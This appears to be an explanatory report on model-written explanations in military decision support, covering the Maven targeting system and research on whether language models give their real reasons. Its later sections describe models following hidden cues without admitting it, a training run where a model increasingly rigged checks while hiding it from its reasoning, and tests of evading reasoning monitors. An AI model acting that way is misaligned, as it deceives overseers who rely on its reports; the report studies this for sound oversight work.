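# Relying on model-written explanations in military decision support, and the requirement that AI be traceable

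## What can be wrong with a model's explanation?

A decision support system is software that analyses information and suggests options, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces want such systems for tasks like telling friendly units from enemy ones, routing forces, allocating supplies and deciding which casualties to treat first. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), most military versions that use artificial intelligence are still in development, though some have reached the field. A growing number include a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can rank targets, compare plans or draft an assessment for a commander's staff, and write a paragraph of reasons for the result. Those reasons may convince the commander even if they don't describe what produced the recommendation.

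Older software did not raise this problem in the same way. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage returns a label and perhaps a confidence score, and a route planner returns a route. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) lists the methods that military planning tools have used, including deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (in which a program improves by trial and reward). It describes language models as a recent addition that can generate candidate plans quickly. The earlier systems were narrow and opaque, so researchers built separate tools to explain them. One common type highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. A language model, by contrast, produces both the recommendation and the reasons for it, in fluent prose that reads like a staff officer's memo. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered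 by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that these reasons are not guaranteed to be correct or faithful.

### Three kinds of explanation

A model-written explanation is any text in which a language model gives reasons for its own recommendation. It comes in three kinds:

- A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its answer, also known as a chain of thought. The model tries out approaches there, checks results and drops what fails.
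- A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, which the user sees in its place.
- An after-the-fact explanation consists of reasons that the model writes once it has settled on an answer, for instance when an officer asks why it preferred one plan.

People who use commercial models normally see a summary or an after-the-fact explanation. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace and that a separate model writes the summary. Anthropic's newest models hide even the summary unless the developer requests it, and some of them may refuse when a user asks for the internal reasoning in the answer itself. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that developers who build on models such as GPT-5.5 also cannot see the raw trace and must request a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

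Full reasoning traces are sometimes available. *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, says customers can ask their account team for access to the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, so a large buyer such as a defence ministry may be able to negotiate it. Some models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek R1, also show their traces. But a contractor who builds a planning tool on one of the three big companies' models and keeps the default settings will get an answer without any reasoning text. Staff can then read only the reasons given in the answer itself, which are probably best treated as after the fact, because a reasoning model has usually settled the matter in its trace before it writes the answer.

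### One recommendation, three questions

Suppose a brigade must retake a town, and its staff asks a model to rank three courses of action (candidate plans). The staff lists an advance along the coast road, then a crossing at the bridge, then a helicopter landing to the north. The model ranks the bridge crossing first, with the explanation that it offers the shortest supply lines.

Now suppose someone changes the supply figures to favour the coast road and runs the request again. The model still ranks the bridge first, so its choice did not depend on supply lines. When the adversary's name is replaced with another country's and nothing else is changed, the model ranks the helicopter landing first. A country's name can matter for good reasons, since armies differ, but this briefing already describes the enemy's forces in detail. Alternatively, the name might make no difference, but the ranking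 might change when the staff lists the three plans in a different order.

Correctness, plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. The recommendation is correct if the bridge is the best of the three plans. The explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. The last two definitions are standard in the field and go back at least to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The bridge may well have the shortest supply lines on the map, as the explanation claims, but the explanation is still unfaithful if the model would have picked the bridge regardless of supply.

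Plausible text can accompany poor advice, including in military planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave language models ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. It graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Models met 58% of the requirements that could be answered from a single document, but only 33% of those that called for a planning judgment no document contained. About six in ten failures were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, so a reader who looks for a wrong sentence in such a brief will usually not find one. The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, so it doesn't show how much better officers would do.

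Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A logistics officer and an infantry commander could differ in the same way over the bridge.

Faithfulness is harder to judge because it depends on how the text relates to the computation behind it, which no reader can see. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines it by comparing the factors an explanation implies were influential with the factors that actually were. In the brigade example, the explanation is unfaithful both because it cites supply lines, which had no influence, and because it omits the adversary's name, the only factor that influenced the answer. To estimate which factors were influential, Matton has a second model rewrite the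 input one factor at a time and measures how the answers shift. This is a systematic version of swapping the country's name. Other tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary with the task and the model.

A model can give reasons other than its real ones without doing anything like lying. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how the answer came about. Training also contributes to the problem. Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that developers' methods and most evaluations reward explanations that people find convincing. The explanations still have some value. Mayne and colleagues report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that, on average,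 a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour in other cases, though some mislead badly.

### Could a name or a list order really decide it?

Experiments make both versions of the story credible, although none used a real operational plan. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios they had built, varying the countries involved. All seven showed some bias by country, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

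More recent models show something similar. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) described the same breach of international law twice, swapping the names of the aggressor and victim, and scored how unevenly seven downloadable models analysed the two versions. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the study compared these scores with those for fictional or uncontested pairs of countries. Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension. The extra unevenness was modest, from 0.5 to 2.1 points on a scale of 0 to 15, but it might still be enough to change a close ranking.

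The order in which options are listed affects some models' choices much more than others'. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had four current models choose which of two qualities a future AI update should improve, and presented each pair in both orders. Swapping the options reversed 19% of the clear choices by GPT-5.6 Terra and 46% of those by Claude Sonnet 5. These figures should not be applied to a planning tool, because the subject is remote from war and the models answered without a reasoning trace. In a test of hotel recommendations, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), order made little difference to most models, but one favoured the first hotel on the list by about 26 percentage points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, the effect is concentrated where the two options are close in value. If that holds for military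 plans, list order would matter most when the plans are nearly equal, which is when a staff has most use for advice.

The closest parallel to the whole example, including the misleading explanation, is a non-military test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). The user in the test mentions a possible investment and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. Claude models' answers often mentioned a possible conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the estimate was biased. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases are small, and they tested no high-stakes tasks.

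### What the commander does in each case

A commander might read the explanation and check its claims but have no time to rerun the model with different names or with the input reordered. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful, so there are four possible combinations.

If the bridge is the best plan and the model did choose it for its supply lines, the commander asks the logistics officer whether the route will hold, hears that it will, and approves. Checking the reason also checks much of the recommendation, because the recommendation depends on that reason.

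The recommendation can also be wrong when the explanation is faithful. Suppose the model chose the bridge for its supply lines but used a map made before last week's flood. A commander who knows about the flood can spot the mistake from the explanation and reject the plan. If nobody on the staff knows about the flood, they will accept the plan as they would any other.

Suppose the system recommends the best plan but its explanation is unfaithful, citing supply lines that played no part in the choice. If the commander agrees with the explanation and approves the plan, no harm is done that day. But the commander now wrongly believes that the system weighs logistics sensibly, and will bring that belief to the next operation against a different adversary. The explanation can also do immediate harm if its claim about supply lines is mistaken, because the commander may then reject the best plan.

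The remaining case is a wrong recommendation with an unfaithful explanation. The coast road is the better plan, but the model recommends the bridge because of the adversary's name. The commander has the supply claim checked, finds that it is true, and approves the wrong plan. The check was conscientious, but the supply claim had no bearing on the model's choice. Had the explanation given the adversary's name as the reason, any competent staff would have stopped. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this danger in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

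The commander could read the same sentence about supply lines in all four cases. Nothing in its wording shows which case it is.

### Trusting too much and too little

Someone who approves the wrong plan because the system ranked it first is showing automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect guidance, such as by sending a brigade across a bridge where its own scouts have reported an ambush. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, nobody checks a mined coast road because the model's brief does not mention the mines. The planning briefs in MA-Bench failed mostly by leaving things out, so errors of omission deserve at least as much worry as errors of commission.

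The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A commander can't achieve this by trusting every recommendation, or by rejecting them all, which would avoid bad advice but make the system useless. The commander needs something that helps distinguish good advice from bad. An explanation can do this, as in the case of the flooded route. But an explanation that makes every recommendation more convincing by about the same amount reduces algorithm aversion while increasing automation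 bias.

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. The third, that AI be "traceable", requires that the relevant personnel understand the technology and that its methods, data and documentation be open to audit. A system that writes out its reasons seems to be an easy way to provide some of that understanding. But the principle serves little purpose unless it supports human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to notice a bad recommendation and stop anyone from acting on it. Does a plausible but unfaithful explanation weaken or strengthen that oversight?

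## Where do commanders already use model-written recommendations?

The US military already gets recommendations from language models, mainly through two systems. Commanders and their staffs use the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets, and staff across the Defense Department use GenAI.mil, a chat service, for planning papers and other unclassified work. Both spread quickly in 2026. Officials have been fairly open about how many people use these tools and how fast the tools work, but have disclosed little about what users see on the screen, so it is hard to know how often commanders read a model's reasons, or whether Maven displays any.

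### Maven and the campaign against Iran

Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, merges intelligence and other data from separate systems and greatly speeds up targeting, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). KTVZ, a local broadcaster, describes a March video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the software identifying potential targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said the same job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections around by hand.

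Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in 2024, but its role is only partly public. The Jerusalem Post, relaying Reuters, mentions prompts and workflows built with Claude. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, summarises BBC reporting that Claude helped organise satellite images and drone footage, identify potential targets and support intelligence research.

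The biggest test was Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley credits Maven with helping the campaign reach 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Harper reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps widened its own access from October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

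Maven runs other algorithms as well as Claude, and the Pentagon has not published which targets came from Claude, from other software or from human analysts. These figures therefore don't show that a language model chose all 13,000 targets.

The best public description of Maven's output comes from the Washington Post's sources, as relayed in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. They said the system gave precise coordinates for strikes and ranked the targets by importance, which amounts to recommending what to hit first. The public accounts do not mention a confidence score, links to the underlying intelligence or a written reason for each target. Maven may well show some of these, but outsiders have seen little of it beyond demonstrations and leaks.

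This gap matters for faithfulness. If Maven shows only a ranked list, commanders can't explain its order, but they also can't be misled by false reasons until somebody asks the model to justify an entry. If it does show written reasons, every entry raises the problem of the brigade's bridge. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with exact coordinates and priorities invite too much deference. Coordinates can persuade much as prose can, because a location accurate to a few metres looks like careful work even when the building has changed hands.

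### Who approves, and how fast?

Officials have said only in general terms who approves targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement that AI tools sift data in seconds and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to Newswav. President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. In these statements, neither man specified the rank of the person who approves a target that Maven has proposed, or what that person must check first.

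David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. According to the officials, Maven only supports it. But the distinction becomes less clear as the list of targets grows. A commander who has time to study only fifty targets out of a thousand will probably study the fifty at the top, so the software's ranking strongly influences which strikes happen even when a person approves each one.

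The time people have to review each target is the hardest thing to establish, because the Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or how long they took. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 strikes in 38 days averages one about every four minutes. These averages don't show how long a commander had to decide, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. If fifty teams had split the first day's list evenly and worked around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes.

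The pace may also rise. Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from the book *Project Maven*. At that rate, even fifty teams would have about 14 minutes per target. That is enough time to read a paragraph of reasons and perhaps check one claim, but hardly enough to re-examine the intelligence behind the recommendation.

The number of proposed targets that reviewers rejected in Epic Fury is not public. If they approved nearly everything, either the proposals were very good or the review was weak, and a sample of accepted and rejected targets could help show which. The nearest evidence on how operators behave comes from Israel. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, reporting on a targeting system called Lavender indicates that operators often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. Lavender is not a chatbot, so their deference did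 not depend on persuasive prose.

### Which models are in use now?

Claude is no longer one of the models commanders use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". In late February the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out (Fortune, 2026). A district judge ruled against the Pentagon over the designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

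Accounts differ on when the Pentagon actually stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, along with about 90% of classified work overall. The BBC's sources said that Claude remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the remaining 10% included Iran work outside Maven. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by October 5.

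Several companies are now competing to fill the gap. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, Scientific American reports. On May 1 the department expanded the list of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Commanders may not use all eight. In connection with Maven, Michael named newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said that Maven users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either.

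A model's popularity and speed are poor evidence that its advice is good. Users may prefer a model because its answers are better or because they are better written, and Michael's remarks do not show which. The department also has not said which versions run in Maven, which of them rank targets, or whether users can see a reasoning summary.

The change of models also limits what anyone can learn from Epic Fury. If officers spent the spring learning where Claude's target lists tended to go wrong, much of that knowledge may be useless with ChatGPT or Grok, which have different failings. Further changes are likely to come quickly, since the department's January 2026 strategy calls for new models within 30 days of release.

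### Staff papers on GenAI.mil

Commanders are perhaps most likely to encounter model-written explanations in routine documents rather than target lists. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data at Impact Level 5. Officials describe the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration.

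The user interface here is better documented. It is a chat window with uploaded files, projects and customised versions of the chatbot. A user who asks it to compare two supply plans will get a written answer, normally with reasons, and can ask for more. There is no reported time limit, and the user, usually a staff officer, may have hours or days to check the answer before a commander sees it.

Samuel Canter, who has served as a staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House, explains in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) that a typical staff assignment ends in a paper, a course of action or a decision brief. If an officer pastes a model's reasoning into such a brief, it reaches the commander under the officer's name, and the commander may read it as the considered judgment of someone who can answer questions about it. The officer can defend the argument but doesn't know whether it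 describes why the model recommended the plan.

One official told Vincent that team members may not bring in a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". This rule might improve the work if people use the model to find holes in drafts they wrote themselves. It could also produce many recommendations that a model drafted and a person later put their name to. The reporting on GenAI.mil does not mention any requirement to mark which passages a model wrote.

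Canter writes that Pentagon staff still do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, making charts, writing papers and coordinating between offices. Another official complained to Vincent that a task that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox.

### Agents that propose targets

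An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching databases, running calculations and calling other software. The Pentagon wants agents for command decisions as well as office work. Agent Network, one of the "pace-setting projects" in the January strategy, is supposed to develop them for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The department set a July deadline for the projects' first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry write that it missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. So it is not publicly known what an Agent Network user sees, who approves its proposals or whether any commander relies on it yet.

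*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), a separate report published in June, describes an agent-based tool meant to generate these options and notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. "Within seconds" refers to how fast the options arrive, and a commander could still take an hour to consider them. It is not established whether the tool gives reasons, who must approve an option or how long they have to decide.

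Explanations are harder to judge when they come from agents. A model that ranks three plans works from one briefing, but an agent may have run dozens of searches and discarded most of what it found. A short explanation has to leave out nearly all of that, so a commander can't tell from it whether a report is missing because the agent judged it irrelevant or because a search failed.

### The strike on the school in Minab

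During Epic Fury, Tomahawk missiles destroyed a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reuters reported that outdated and unverified intelligence was to blame. Old intelligence can mislead human analysts as easily as it can mislead software, so the report does not establish that AI contributed to the mistake.

Anonymous officials have alleged that AI tools such as Claude caused the mistake or made it worse by putting the school on a target list based on archived intelligence. One of them called this a theory and said the logic behind the launch was unclear. This is weak evidence for a serious allegation, although the allegation is consistent with what is known about how Central Command was using Maven at the time.

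Even if the allegation is right, it doesn't describe an unfaithful explanation, because there is no public evidence that a model wrote any reasons for striking the school. An old record that still listed the site as military would be outdated information, like the brigade's map from before the flood. Even a completely faithful explanation would have cited that record, and it would have helped only if it gave the record's date or led someone to look at a recent photograph.

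The Pentagon has publicly answered concerns about AI targeting as Cooper did, by saying that humans make the final decisions. That can be true even if the allegation is correct, because a person can approve a target that software has drawn from stale data. It may also be impossible to determine what AI contributed. The US military acknowledged using AI to help with a series of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. When pressed about civilian deaths in the Iraqi strikes, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Investigators would need to know that before they could find out why a model recommended a target.

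The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on these issues on September 16, 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The witnesses were outside experts, none from the Pentagon, and presumably know little more than other outsiders about what Maven's users see.

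A bill from July would go beyond requiring approval by making commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In the Minab case, such a check might have caught the error regardless of how the school got on the list, if the second source was up to date.

As late as November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the department about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Later that month, experts urged the department to resume sharing the kind of information its AI office had supplied before the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

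## Do models give their real reasons?

Models often don't give their real reasons, at least when whatever changed the answer is simple. When researchers slip a hint or a preference into a question and the model's answer moves towards it, the explanation frequently leaves it out. Models are much better at giving their real reasons on problems they can't solve without writing out the steps. Almost all of this evidence comes from exam questions, opinions and coding, and most of it concerns reasoning traces, which people who use commercial models normally can't see. No published study appears to have tested whether models give their real reasons on a military planning task.

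### How researchers test faithfulness

The usual test plants a cue and looks for it in the explanation. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The researcher then asks again, adding a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. The researcher reads the explanation to see whether it admits this, and repeats the procedure over many questions to get a cue-mention rate:

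$$\text{cue-mention rate} = \frac{\text{runs where the cue changed the answer and the explanation admits it}}{\text{runs where the cue changed the answer}}$$

If a cue changes 200 answers and 50 of their explanations cite it as a reason, the rate is 25%. Runs in which the answer stayed the same don't count, because the cue may not have influenced those answers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that removing a comma can be enough to change its answer. A tester who counts these accidental switches as evidence of hidden influence will judge the model less faithful than it is, so careful researchers estimate how often answers switch at random and correct for it.

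Testers also have to decide what counts as an admission. A trace might mention the user's preferred view once and then contain only arguments for it, with no stated decision to go along with the user. Many studies would count this as an admission because the trace mentions the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use a stricter test, counting only traces that state an intention to fit the answer to the preference.

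The cue-mention rate leaves out how often the cue works in the first place. A model that hardly ever follows cues does little harm even if it admits none of them. Gema and colleagues therefore also report the share of all cued answers that follow the cue without admitting it:

$$\text{unacknowledged following} = \text{following rate} \times (1 - \text{cue-mention rate})$$

If a model follows a cue in half of its answers and discloses this in a quarter of those, it follows the cue without disclosing it in 37.5% of all answers.

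Testers can also cut the reasoning trace short or insert a mistake, then make the model answer from the altered trace. If the answer stays the same regardless, it probably did not depend on the trace. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On three of the sets, writing a trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time.

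*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful and matches each to a test, as no single test detects all three. The model may choose its answer first and then make up reasons for it. Planted cues can reveal this. It may also need to generate text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Cutting and altering the trace can reveal this. Or the model may carry information in its exact choice of words, in which case rewording the trace without changing its meaning would make the model perform worse.

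In the brigade example, a single test could easily mislead. Suppose the model compares the three supply routes in its trace, finds the bridge and the coast road almost equal, and chooses the bridge because of the adversary's name, which the trace leaves out. Altering the supply figures in the trace would change the answer, so a tester who tried only that would conclude that the answer depends on the trace. That would be true, but the tester would miss the deciding factor, which only changing the name would reveal.

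### Hints and contradictions, 2023 to 2025

Turpin and colleagues made the planted-cue test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete. In one version, they put worked examples before the question and reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was A. The models then picked A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations defending that answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that had followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

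Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Later models, trained to reason before answering, did better but still usually failed to mention what had changed their answers. Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 six kinds of hint, ranging from a professor's opinion to an answer the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful traces were also longer on average than its faithful ones, so an officer should not assume that a long, thorough-looking trace gives the model's real reasons.

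Chen and colleagues then trained models in six deliberately flawed settings, where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The models learned to give the hinted answer on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their traces.

At the mention rates Anthropic measured, an explanation that doesn't mention a bias is hardly any evidence that the bias is absent. Suppose the staff thinks there is a 30% chance that the adversary's name influenced the ranking, and then reads an explanation that doesn't mention that influence. If models mention such influences 25% of the time, and never mention them falsely, the chance falls only to about 24%. With a mention rate of 90%, it would fall to about 4%.

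Planted hints are artificial, and a critic could object that real staff briefings don't contain them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests models without such hints, by using one question about whether X is bigger than Y and a separate one about whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

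The same Claude model scores 0.04% here but leaves out three hints in four in Anthropic's test, partly because the two figures have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs of questions they asked, most of which were unaffected by bias, while Chen and colleagues divide only by the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The contradiction test also misses any consistent bias. A model that always preferred bridges to coast roads would never contradict itself, however poor its reasons were. The low figures therefore suggest that strong models rarely make up reasons for simple factual comparisons, but they don't show that a model will mention a bias it does have.

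### What newer models do

Gema and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of 2026, on 15 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cue is a preference held by the user. In one scenario, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model sees evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. Sometimes a short summary states the preference, and sometimes the model has to infer it from raw material such as emails, personal notes or a browsing history. The researchers placed identical text either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

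Every model was less likely to report tailoring its answer when the preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, and when it had to infer the preference rather than being told it. The drop in reporting from the user's message to the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models' answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases in every condition, so they hadn't simply ignored the tool output.

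Instructions didn't reliably narrow the gap. Telling a model that somebody would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking it to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but for the Qwen 3.5 models this was mostly because they more often followed the user's own message without saying so.

The absolute rates of admission call for some caution. Each preference has only two sides, so an answer can match the cue by luck, in which case there is no influence to admit. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm side without the cue, but some lucky matches probably remain. The rates also depend on which AI model graded the traces, and a second grader gave every model a higher rate. The differences between conditions are more reliable, because both graders found the same gaps.

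That comparison matters most for agents. An agent preparing options for a commander might search old orders and emails, infer that the commander likes bold manoeuvres, and rank the helicopter landing first. The commander would then see their own preference presented as analysis, and that preference would have come from the sort of source that models are least likely to acknowledge.

The Pentagon mostly uses closed models, so outsiders depend on what the developers choose to publish. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) continue to report some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning traces are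 less faithful than those of an earlier model in some scenarios. Google DeepMind doesn't report on faithfulness systematically. The audit leaves out xAI, the maker of Grok, and outsiders can't apply these partial results to Maven without knowing which model versions it runs.

The reasons a model gives also depend on what the user asks for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business statistics that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. The models warned about this limit in at least 91.7% of their answers when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, just one answer in 200 included the warning. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal question restored it in most cases.

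Okumura didn't measure what had produced the answers, so this was not a faithfulness test. But the models could evidently generate the warning, and they left it out when somebody wanted a decision, as staff officers nearly always do. An explanation that omits a plan's weak point may therefore reflect the form of the request. The planning briefs in MA-Bench fit that pattern, since they failed mostly by omission.

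### Training can remove the mention and leave the behaviour

A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its trace might try to train the model not to write it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's behaviour but also applied to its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as rigging the checks that a program has to pass.

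Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26% during training, while the related vocabulary in the traces fell by 61% (main passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

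In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the traces, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. Even at the end of the run with the penalty on its traces, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

A defence contractor that wanted a planning tool without national bias might penalise every reasoning trace that mentioned the adversary's nationality in training. The tool would then probably mention nationality less often, whether or not its rankings became fairer, and testers would lose their easiest way of detecting any remaining bias.

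### When the model needs the written steps

A strong objection to most of the results so far is that the hint experiments test traces where they are least useful. A model can act on a professor's opinion without working through any steps, so the opinion need not appear in the trace, and its absence reveals little about how the model handles a difficult problem.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes one of the experiments. A model had to solve a difficult science question in one subject while disguising its reasoning as work in another, such as chemistry made to look like physics. A second model judged whether the hidden subject was present. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to avoid detection, because they needed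 the written steps to solve the problem and those steps revealed the hidden subject.

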